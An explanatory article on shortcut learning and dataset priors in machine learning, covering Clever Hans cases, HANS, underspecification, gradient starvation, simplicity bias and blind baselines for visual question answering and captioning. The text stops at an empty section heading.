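# Testing whether a model relies on dataset priors: shortcut learning and evaluation under distribution shift

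## What shortcut learning is and why an ordinary test set hides it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model reaches the right answers by a rule that its designers did not intend and that stops working when circumstances change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that seems to recognise cows but fails when they appear away from grassland, because it had learned to rely on the grass. Such behaviour is nicknamed "Clever Hans", after a case from animal psychology. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans, a horse, appeared to understand human language, but closer examination showed that he was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

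A shortcut usually doesn't lower a model's test score, because the ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data. If the cows in the training images stand on grass, the cows in the test images do too. To detect a shortcut, researchers have to build a different kind of test, and much of the work on building such tests comes from two tasks that combine images and language.

### Two tasks and two kinds of test

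In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it and picks an answer, typically from a long fixed list. If the image shows unripe bananas and the question is "What colour are the bananas?", the model should answer "green". In image captioning, the model receives only an image and writes a sentence about it word by word. For a photograph of sheep on a slope, it might write "a herd of sheep grazing on a hillside".

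Visual question answering and image captioning both require evidence from the image, but a model can do well at either without it. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model asked about a banana's colour can ignore the picture, answer "yellow" and usually be right. In captioning, Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network might label a lush, hilly, empty landscape a "herd of grazing sheep".

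The *dataset prior is* how often each answer or word occurs in the training data, overall or given part of the input. The *language prior* is the dataset prior given only the question or the preceding words, without the image, such as how often bananas are described as "yellow". A *spurious cue* is a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right, such as grass in pictures of cows. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work. A model trained on data that contains a spurious cue may or may not learn a shortcut based on it.

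Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the known answers in a *training set*. A good score on those examples proves little, since the model may have memorised them, so developers set some examples aside before training and score the model on these *held-out* examples. They normally split the data at random, so the held-out examples follow the same distribution as the training data. This is an *in-distribution test*, which papers often call an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"). In a *shifted test*, the tester deliberately changes the link between a spurious cue and the right answer. The *shift gap* is a trained model's accuracy on the in-distribution test minus its accuracy on the shifted test.

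A random split catches memorisation, but it also carries every spurious cue over into the test. Suppose the cue points to the right answer in a share $p$ of the test examples. If the model's accuracy is $a$ on those examples and $b$ on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

In an invented test set, 95% of the bananas are yellow and the rest are green. A model that always answers "yellow" gets every yellow banana right ($a = 1$) and every green one wrong ($b = 0$), so it scores 95%. A model that bases its answer on the fruit in the picture and gets 95% of both colours right also scores 95%. If the test is changed so that only 5% of the bananas are yellow, the always-yellow model drops to 5% and the other model still scores 95%.

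Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. Developers use validation splits to choose between versions of a model, so a model that relies on a shortcut can be selected and then score well in the final evaluation too. Delzer and Bender also complain that researchers study this same problem under several names (shortcut learning, simplicity bias, Clever Hans) and mostly cite their own community.

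### Where shortcuts lie among decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues define a decision rule as any relationship between inputs and outputs. They locate shortcuts within nested sets of all the rules a model could implement, where each further test narrows the set of remaining rules. Their toy example is a small network that must distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right.

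The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "say star whenever the picture contains a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The next set contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, giving the right output on the training pictures but the wrong one on new pictures of the same kind. The set inside that contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test. In the toy example, these include classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and by position. The innermost set contains the intended rules, here the ones based on shape, which keep working when the shapes move or change size. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the in-distribution test but fall outside the innermost set, and they fail when the test data are shifted.

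The three-layer, fully connected network learned to classify the pictures by position. It easily classified new pictures from the same source, but did no better than chance once position no longer indicated the category. Testing it on more in-distribution pictures would not have revealed which rule it had learned, because shape and position always indicate the same category in those pictures.

Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the rule to learn, either. People expect that rule, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on the observer. A tester therefore has to state the intended rule before the results of a shifted test can be interpreted. The map also doesn't predict which rule a given network will learn. That depends partly on architecture, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned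 the position shortcut. It also depends partly on how training favours frequent patterns.

### Horses, hospitals and word overlap

By the end of the 2010s, researchers had documented shortcuts well beyond VQA and captioning. The systems in the cases below are now outdated, but the experiments are still good examples of how to detect a shortcut.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images, both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse". The researchers then computed heatmaps showing how much each part of an image contributed to the decision. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. On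 certain pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, which held a source tag, a kind of copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one.

Heatmaps can mislead, so the later image edits are better evidence. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed the artefact for almost a decade, although the benchmark was widely used.

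The tag was only one of the classifier's rules. When the researchers clustered its heatmaps, they found that it recognised other horse pictures by the horse and rider, or by wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. A model can use both sound rules and shortcuts, and its overall accuracy combines the results of both. The neural network also used a shortcut, identifying aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image border, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

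In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested it on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it; guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

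Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the joint test. The X-rays also contained enough information to identify the hospital, since a separate network did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from either place. When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia network within each hospital, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the 0.931 probably came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients.

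To check that the uneven rates were responsible, the researchers assembled new training cohorts in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Strengthening the cue therefore improved the ordinary test result while making the model no better, and possibly worse, at detecting pneumonia. The decline is uncertain because the Indiana set contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, which makes its scores imprecise. In the original, unadjusted data, the network did significantly worse externally in only three of the five comparisons.

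The third case comes from natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the two sentences share all their words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, they found 2,158 examples where this rule gave the right answer and 261 where it gave the wrong one.

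Those 261 examples were part of a training set of 392,702. If a test set contains such examples in the same proportion, a model that gets every one wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which is too little to notice in an ordinary test score.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, and in half the pairs the rule being tested gives the wrong answer. BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on pairs where the rules gave the right answer and between 4% and 16% on pairs where they gave the wrong one.

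Chance on HANS is 50%. A model that merely found the sentences confusing should have scored near that, but BERT scored far below it, which requires a systematic tendency towards the wrong answer. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% where the right answer was "entailment" and 77% where it was not, so their mistakes were not biased towards the rule's answer. Lack of capacity is also a poor explanation for BERT's result, because it scored close to 100% after the researchers added HANS-like examples to the training data. Some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the templates, since BERT coped with some sentence types left out of training but failed completely on others.

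### Equal scores, different rules

A spurious cue in a dataset may not by itself determine whether a model trained on it learns a shortcut. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If developers select only on the in-distribution score, they end up with an arbitrary one of these models.

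Underspecification differs from a structural conflict between the data and the task. As an example of such a conflict, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors leave around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks may carry information that is not otherwise in the image, so even the best possible in-distribution model would have to use them, and two models with identical training should show the same defect. Under underspecification, two such models can learn different rules because the training data support a good rule and a bad one equally well.

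In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fifty times on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed, to see how much the resulting models would differ. Ordinary accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. Because pixelation does not target any particular spurious cue, the experiment shows that the models differ but not which rules they follow.

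McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI a hundred times. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out examples. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyer, their scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the models as falling into two groups, one that used syntax with some success and one that used something close to a bag-of-words rule, which ignores word order.

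Models with similar test scores can also differ in how closely they follow social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a hundred BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings all correlated about equally well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). They then measured how strongly each model associated occupations with women. The correlation between this measure and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

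A spurious cue in the data makes a shortcut possible but does not prove that a model uses it. Each trained model must therefore be tested separately, and a claim about a training method needs evidence from several training runs. The BERT models that did best on the swapped sentences lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, so in this case avoiding the shortcut did not require giving up ordinary accuracy.

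### The logic of a shifted test

The reasoning behind a shifted test comes down to three premises:

1. In the training data, the cue predicts the right answer.
2. The test breaks that link, while the intended rule still gives the right answer.
3. A model that uses the cue will then err in a predictable direction, towards the answer that the cue suggests.

HANS meets all of these premises. The counts of 2,158 and 261 show that word overlap predicts entailment in the training data, the templates break that link, and BERT errs towards "entailment", as predicted. The Indiana test is weaker on the second and third premises. Its X-rays came only from outpatients, and curators labelled them by a different procedure, so more than the link between hospital and disease had changed. A lower AUC also doesn't show the direction of the errors. The cohorts with adjusted pneumonia rates matter so much to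 that study because the researchers changed the link in them and held the rest as steady as they could.

How far accuracy should fall depends on how the tester changes the link between the cue and the answer. If the cue stops being informative, as position did for the stars and moons, a model that relies on it drops to chance accuracy. If the cue now points to a wrong answer, the model drops below chance, which is much harder to explain by the difficulty of the examples. VQA-CP, a rearranged version of a VQA dataset, applies the same principle by changing which answers are frequent between training and test. In the banana example, a model that relies on the language prior should keep answering "yellow" when shown green bananas. Wrong answers spread over "brown", "red" and "white" would point to some other fault, such as poor colour recognition.

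## Why training favours the frequent answer and the frequent word

A VQA model gives a probability to every answer on its list. Developers usually train it to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one example is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If $p$ is 1 the loss is zero, if $p$ is 1/2 the loss is one bit, and every further halving of $p$ adds a bit. Training favours the frequent answer in large part because this loss can fall a long way before the model uses the image.

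### How much the image can lower the loss

Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. A model that sees only the question does best by reproducing the language prior. Its average loss is then $H(A \mid Q)$, the *conditional entropy* of the answer given the question, which measures the uncertainty that the question leaves open. The best model with access to the image as well has an average loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty that question and image together leave open, for example because the picture is blurred or the annotators disagree. The difference is the *conditional mutual information*:

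$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V).$$

Once a model has learned the language prior, it can gain at most the information that the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides.

These two losses are minima because of a standard identity. If the answers follow a distribution $p$ and the model predicts $r$, the expected loss is $H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)$, is zero when $p$ and $r$ are equal and positive otherwise.

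Suppose a model can choose among 1,000 answers. If it guesses uniformly, its loss is $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits. Now suppose the question is "What colour is the fridge?" and the answer in the data is "white" 90% of the time and "black" 10% of the time. A model that knows this has a loss of

$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

If the picture always determines the colour, a model that uses the image can reduce the loss to zero. The question alone therefore accounts for about 95% of the possible reduction, and the image for the remaining 5%.

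The image matters more for accuracy, which it raises from 90% to 100%. Without the image, the model correctly gives "black" a probability of 10%, but if it outputs the most probable answer, it misses every black fridge, just as the always-yellow model missed every green banana.

Whether 0.47 bits per question is enough to make a model learn to use the image may depend on how many such questions it sees. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimises the combined length of the rule and the data encoded with it. Suppose a rule for reading a fridge's colour from pixels takes a million bits more to write down than the 90/10 split. If it saves 0.47 bits per question, it gives a shorter total after about 2.1 million fridge questions. Training doesn't literally compute code lengths, but on a semi-synthetic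 benchmark Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features along the same path as an optimal compressor. On this account, more data can also make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning, so it doesn't always help.

### Near-optimal models that ignore the image

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) apply the same decomposition to current vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. They want to explain "mirage", these models' tendency to answer questions about images they never received.

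They define a model's *grounding* as the average KL divergence between its answer distributions for the same question with two different images. Grounding is zero exactly when swapping the image never changes the answer probabilities. A *mirage solution* is a model with zero grounding whose loss is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Their first proposition is that the best model with zero grounding has a loss exactly $I(A;V \mid Q)$ above the minimum. If this gap is at most $\varepsilon$, a mirage solution exists, and a developer cannot tell from a low loss whether the model uses the image.

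The proof assumes that the model can represent any conditional distribution, and it concerns the average loss over the whole data distribution, not over a finite training set. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show that training selects a mirage solution. Their claim that more data from the same distribution cannot separate the two models is too strong, because the model that uses the image has the lower loss whenever $I(A;V \mid Q)$ is above zero, and enough training could in principle find it.

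A second proposition concerns inputs that never appear in training. Ordinary training data pair each question with a relevant image, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds to a blank or unrelated one. If the model responds by averaging over the images that its training corpus makes likely for the question, it will answer as if it had seen a typical image. This averaging is an assumption about the model that the proof does not establish.

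Ahmed and colleagues gave 4,751 real questions from ten domains to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the accompanying images. On 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Much of that could be luck, since at least one model was correct on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while five models guessing at random would have reached 69.9%. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works, the figure was 17.5%.

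The average gain in accuracy from adding the image is more informative. It was 77 percentage points on DocVQA, which asks about documents, and 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, which asks expert-level medical questions. So the premise of the first proposition may nearly hold in some domains and clearly fails in others. Neither measurement estimates $I(A;V \mid Q)$, because an image can change the probabilities of the answers without changing which answer is most likely, and a weak model may fail to use information in the image.

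Ahmed and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on ordinary questions with valid images. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but the share of responses that treated blank or wrong images as valid evidence also rose, from 44.7% to 96.4%. They then trained it on the same questions plus examples with blank or wrong images, for which the target was a refusal. With this method, which they call *support completion*, the share fell to 6.1%, but the model now declined 22.2% of the questions with valid images.

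This experiment is good evidence for the second proposition, because the model behaved badly on inputs missing from its training, and training on them mostly fixed the problem. It is weaker evidence for the first, since a model could read valid images carefully and still never have learned to decline. Ahmed and colleagues also hypothesize that the language part of such a model starts near its optimum, which deprives the image part of a training signal. This hypothesis relies on older theory about which features networks learn first.

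### Why networks learn the easy cue first

The fridge example shows how learning one cue can slow the learning of another. Let the log-odds of "white" be $b + wx$, where $x$ is $+1$ if the picture shows a white fridge and $-1$ if it shows a black one. The model can learn the language prior through $b$, but $w$ has to grow for it to use the image. On each example, gradient descent increases $w$ in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

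At the start $p$ is 0.5 on every example, so the average push is 0.5. Once $b$ has fit the prior, $1-p$ is 0.1 for white fridges and 0.9 for black ones, and the average push falls to $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. With a 99/1 split it would fall to 0.02. In this toy model $w$ could grow as fast as $b$, because $x$ is given as an input. A real network has to learn to compute something like $x$ from pixels, and by the time it has made progress, fitting the prior may already have removed most of the push.

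*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a two-class task with cross-entropy loss and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) when two features differ in strength and their learning interacts. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which the network is so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters.

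In one of their demonstrations, a network learned a curved boundary between two classes of points that formed interlocking curves. When the researchers moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, even though the vertical position was also informative. Longer training and the usual forms of regularisation did not change this.

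The theorem compares trained networks, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that it does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse the training process in a two-layer network without the linear approximation. In their task, the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ (exclusive or, XOR), so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input matches the label in all but a small share of the examples.

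The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Its growing confidence on the examples where this cue works slows all further learning. With about enough data to learn XOR had the cue been absent, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, as with the 10% of black fridges, the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the spurious feature.

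The fridge arithmetic makes this recovery plausible. Black fridges supply only a tenth of the push on $w$ at the start, but half of it once the model has learned the prior. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a shortcut no longer produces much gradient, the examples that contradict it can carry enough relative weight for a capable model to learn the intended feature. The theory therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a model learns the shortcut first than to the claim that it relies on the shortcut forever.

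### What makes a cue easy

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find rules that use simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. They proved an extreme version of the bias for a network with one hidden layer, trained on synthetic data with hinge loss, an alternative to cross-entropy. Two features each predicted the label perfectly, but one needed a single threshold and the other needed two. The network relied on the first, and training barely changed its initial weights on the second.

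They found the same pattern in larger networks trained on composite images, each with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Several standard image classifiers used only the digit, and randomly replacing the photographs did not change their output. The classifiers could have learned from the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the photographs alone.

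In another experiment, the simple feature was only 95% reliable, while several complex ones were fully reliable. Small networks still used the simple one, and scored about 95% on the test but more than 98% on the training set. When the data lacked the simple feature, they learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The bias therefore lowered their accuracy even on an in-distribution test. These experiments all used data built for the purpose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers resort to such data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature".

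Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue that can lead a model to rely on it. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They compared trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier, because even that classifier may make some use of a spurious cue. When the intended feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did if the researchers scaled it up 64-fold, and this excess was larger in deeper networks. With pictures of coloured shapes, making one shape larger had a similar effect.

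Their theory covers very wide two-layer networks and uses several approximations. In it, linear networks show no availability bias, but networks with ReLU units (the standard nonlinearity) favour the more available of two equally predictive features. They also tested an ordinary image classifier on photographs of birds against land or water. The bird was 99% predictive of the label, yet the classifier relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified.

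Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes predictivity with availability. They do not fully separate the two either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label. The distinction hardly changes the forecast for VQA. The language prior is often highly predictive and is available from a few words of the question, whereas using the image requires the model to find the right object and recognise the right property.

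A cue can also be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the same position and colour throughout each class. A network trained on these images scored 15.56% on clean test images, compared with 94.01% after normal training. A network first trained on clean images developed the same kind of failure after the researchers fine-tuned it on the altered ones. The pixel predicted the class perfectly in training, so there were no counterexamples to push the network towards using the content of the photographs.

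### When the image settles the answer

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that training can prefer a shortcut even when the intended evidence determines the answer completely and the spurious cue adds nothing. Much of VQA is close to this situation, since a clear picture shows what colour the fridge is.

Each example in the researchers' data has 300 inputs. One equals the label exactly, another is a shortcut that is ten times larger but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, and it fitted all of them. On new examples, it got about 90% right where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% right where it did not. Its accuracy on an in-distribution test would therefore be about 84%, but it fell below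 40% when the researchers made the shortcut wrong 90% of the time.

This happens because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, even after the model classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent then moves towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. (The margin is the model's output multiplied by the label, $+1$ or $-1$.) Using the intended feature alone takes a weight of 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same margin on the examples where it works. The model can fit the exceptions by memorising their noise, and with enough noise inputs, combining the shortcut with memorisation takes smaller weights than relying on the intended feature.

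Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if the shortcut is large enough, fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, and there are many noise inputs relative to exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. They also prove that, in that case, a classifier with the same margin on every example uses only the intended feature, and they propose loss functions that encourage equal margins.

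This seems to conflict with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear networks have no availability bias, but the settings differ. Hermann and colleagues analyse a whole distribution with two features, so their model has no particular examples to memorise. In the work of Puli and colleagues, the model relies on the shortcut because a finite training set lets it fit the exceptions through noise. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) finds a related difference within a single linear model. With unlimited noisy data, cross-entropy training weights each cue by its reliability. With noiseless data, the size of the cue matters instead, and shortcuts keep their influence even though the intended feature predicts the label perfectly.

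None of these theorems covers a full vision-language model. But they make it unsafe to assume that a VQA model uses the image just because the image contains the answer and the training loss is near zero.

### From answers to captions

Ahmed and colleagues deal only with question answering, but the chain rule of probability extends the decomposition to captions. A captioning model predicts each word $W_t$ from the image and the preceding words $W_{<t}$, which take the place of the question. The most that the image can lower the loss for the whole caption $W$ is

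$$I(W;V) = \sum_t I(W_t;V \mid W_{<t}).$$

In the caption "a herd of sheep grazing on a hillside", the word "of" is almost certain after "a herd", so the image adds very little information. The next word could be "sheep", "cattle" or "elephants", and the image helps a lot in predicting it. If 90% of the training captions that begin "a herd of sheep" continue with "grazing" and the rest with "standing", the preceding words leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next word, as in the fridge example. A model that relies on those words and always picks the most probable continuation will write "grazing" even when the sheep are standing in a barn.

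A captioning model needs the image to know whether to write about sheep or buses, but after using it to choose the first noun, the model can rely on the language prior for much of the rest. This is hard to detect from the average loss, since many of the words in a caption are easy to predict from the text.

During training, a captioning model usually predicts each word with the help of the preceding words from a caption written by a person who saw the picture. Those words already carry information about the image, so the model gains less from using the image itself. When the model writes its own caption, it relies on its own preceding words instead. If it starts with "a herd of" for an empty hillside, the language prior favours "sheep" and then "grazing", so one mistake leads to a fluent description of animals that are not there. CHAIR measures this kind of error by how often captions mention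 absent objects.

The first mistake may have a different cause from the later ones. A model that writes "herd" because the image shows green hills is using the image, but with the scenery as a spurious cue for the animals. Comparing it with a model given no image would not expose that shortcut, so a test has to check the objects in the caption against those in the picture.

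## Measuring what can be answered without the evidence

Before building a shifted test, a tester has to find out which spurious cues the data contain. The easiest way is to run a *blind baseline*, a model or rule that answers without the evidence the task is about. If it does much better than chance, some answers can be predicted from something other than that evidence.

### Three baselines for visual questions

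A VQA tester can build three blind baselines from the training set and score each on the in-distribution test:

1. A rule that gives the most frequent answer for each question type. The tester groups the training questions by their first few words, such as "how many" or "what colour is the", and answers every test question with the commonest answer in its group.
2. A question-only model. The tester trains an ordinary VQA model on whole questions but leaves out the images. Unlike the rule, it can learn that bananas are mostly yellow and fridges mostly white.
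3. An image-only model, which receives the picture but not the question. It does well if, for example, people who see a tennis match nearly always ask which sport it is.

The tester also trains the same architecture with both inputs, so that the models being compared differ only in the missing input. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports the first two baselines for VQA v2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, overall and by type of answer.

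| | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer per question type | 32.06 | 64.42 | 26.95 | 8.76 |
| Question-only model | 43.01 | 67.95 | 30.97 | 27.20 |
| Same model with the image | 51.61 | 73.06 | 34.41 | 39.85 |

The question-only model reaches 83% of the full model's score. The image adds 12.7 points on "other" answers, such as colours and objects, but only 3.4 points on numbers. That gain may be small because the numbers can be guessed from the questions, or because the model could not count. A stronger model of the time, MCB, scored 59.71% overall, so the images held more usable information than the 8.6-point gain in the table reflects.

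VQA v2 was designed to weaken the language prior in an earlier version, VQA v1. It paired each v1 question with a second, similar image that has a different answer, and the question-only score fell from 48.23% to 43.01%. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) found that "2" made up 31% of the answers to "how many" questions in the first version and still 27% in the second. People also rarely ask whether a picture contains something, such as a clock tower, unless it does. In an experiment the paper cites, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%.

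### Hypotheses without premises

In natural language inference, the blind baseline receives the hypothesis but not the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and word pairs, to predict whether a hypothesis was entailed, contradicted or neither. Its accuracy on SNLI, a standard dataset, was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common class. On the two MNLI test sets, its accuracy was 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common class.

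These cues came from the way the datasets were made. Crowdworkers received a sentence and had to write three new ones: one that must be true, one that might be and one that can't be. To find out which habits they had fallen into, Gururangan and colleagues computed the *pointwise mutual information* of each word and class,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})},$$

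which is high when the two occur together more often than independence would predict. Words like "nobody" and "never" went with contradiction, vague words like "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment. Neutral sentences often added a purpose or a cause, and they were longer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose own example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Even the most telling words were not very frequent, so the 67% rests on many small cues.

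The problem went beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten inference datasets, and that on six the models did better than always guessing the most common class. The problem also arises when a model gets the image without the text. In referring expression tasks, a model has to find the object in an image that a phrase describes. Gururangan and colleagues cite work in which complex models did well on this task without the phrase.

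### An available shortcut may go unused

A high score from a blind model, which doesn't get the image, shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular model uses it when given the image. In VQA v2, the question-only model got about 43% right and the full model about 52%. These figures add up to less than 100%, so the two models could have been right about entirely different questions. Even if the full model got right every question that the blind model answers correctly, this would be weak evidence that it used the shortcut, because a model with perfect vision would get those questions right too.

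Gururangan and colleagues tested more directly whether models use the cues in the hypothesis. They divided each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. DIIN, the best of three full models they tried, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with that, but the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons. DIIN must also have used other rules, because a model that merely repeated fastText's answers would have scored zero on the hard examples.

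A model's wrong answers can be more informative than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that when VQA models gave a wrong answer to a "how many" question, it was usually "2", "1" or "3", which are also the most frequent answers in training. They used this to define a *language prior score*. For each answer to each question type, they take the fraction of times the model is wrong when it gives that answer and multiply it by $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the answer's share of the training answers and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. They then average over answers and question types. But $\sigma(0.31)$ is 0.58 and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.50, so a wrong "2" counts hardly more than a wrong "17". The score mostly measures how often the model is wrong, and I would trust the plain distribution of wrong answers more.

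A small gap between the blind and the full model is also ambiguous, because either the hypotheses give the answers away or the questions are too hard for the model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a benchmark whose hypotheses people wrote, over three rounds, to fool the models of the time. In the second round, the language model RoBERTa scored 43.3% with the premise and 42.6% without it. Neither score is high, since guessing among the three classes would score about 33%. The same model reached about 86% on MNLI, so the gap was probably small because the questions were too hard for it. A blind score therefore needs to be compared with both chance and the full model's score.

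### Current models with no image

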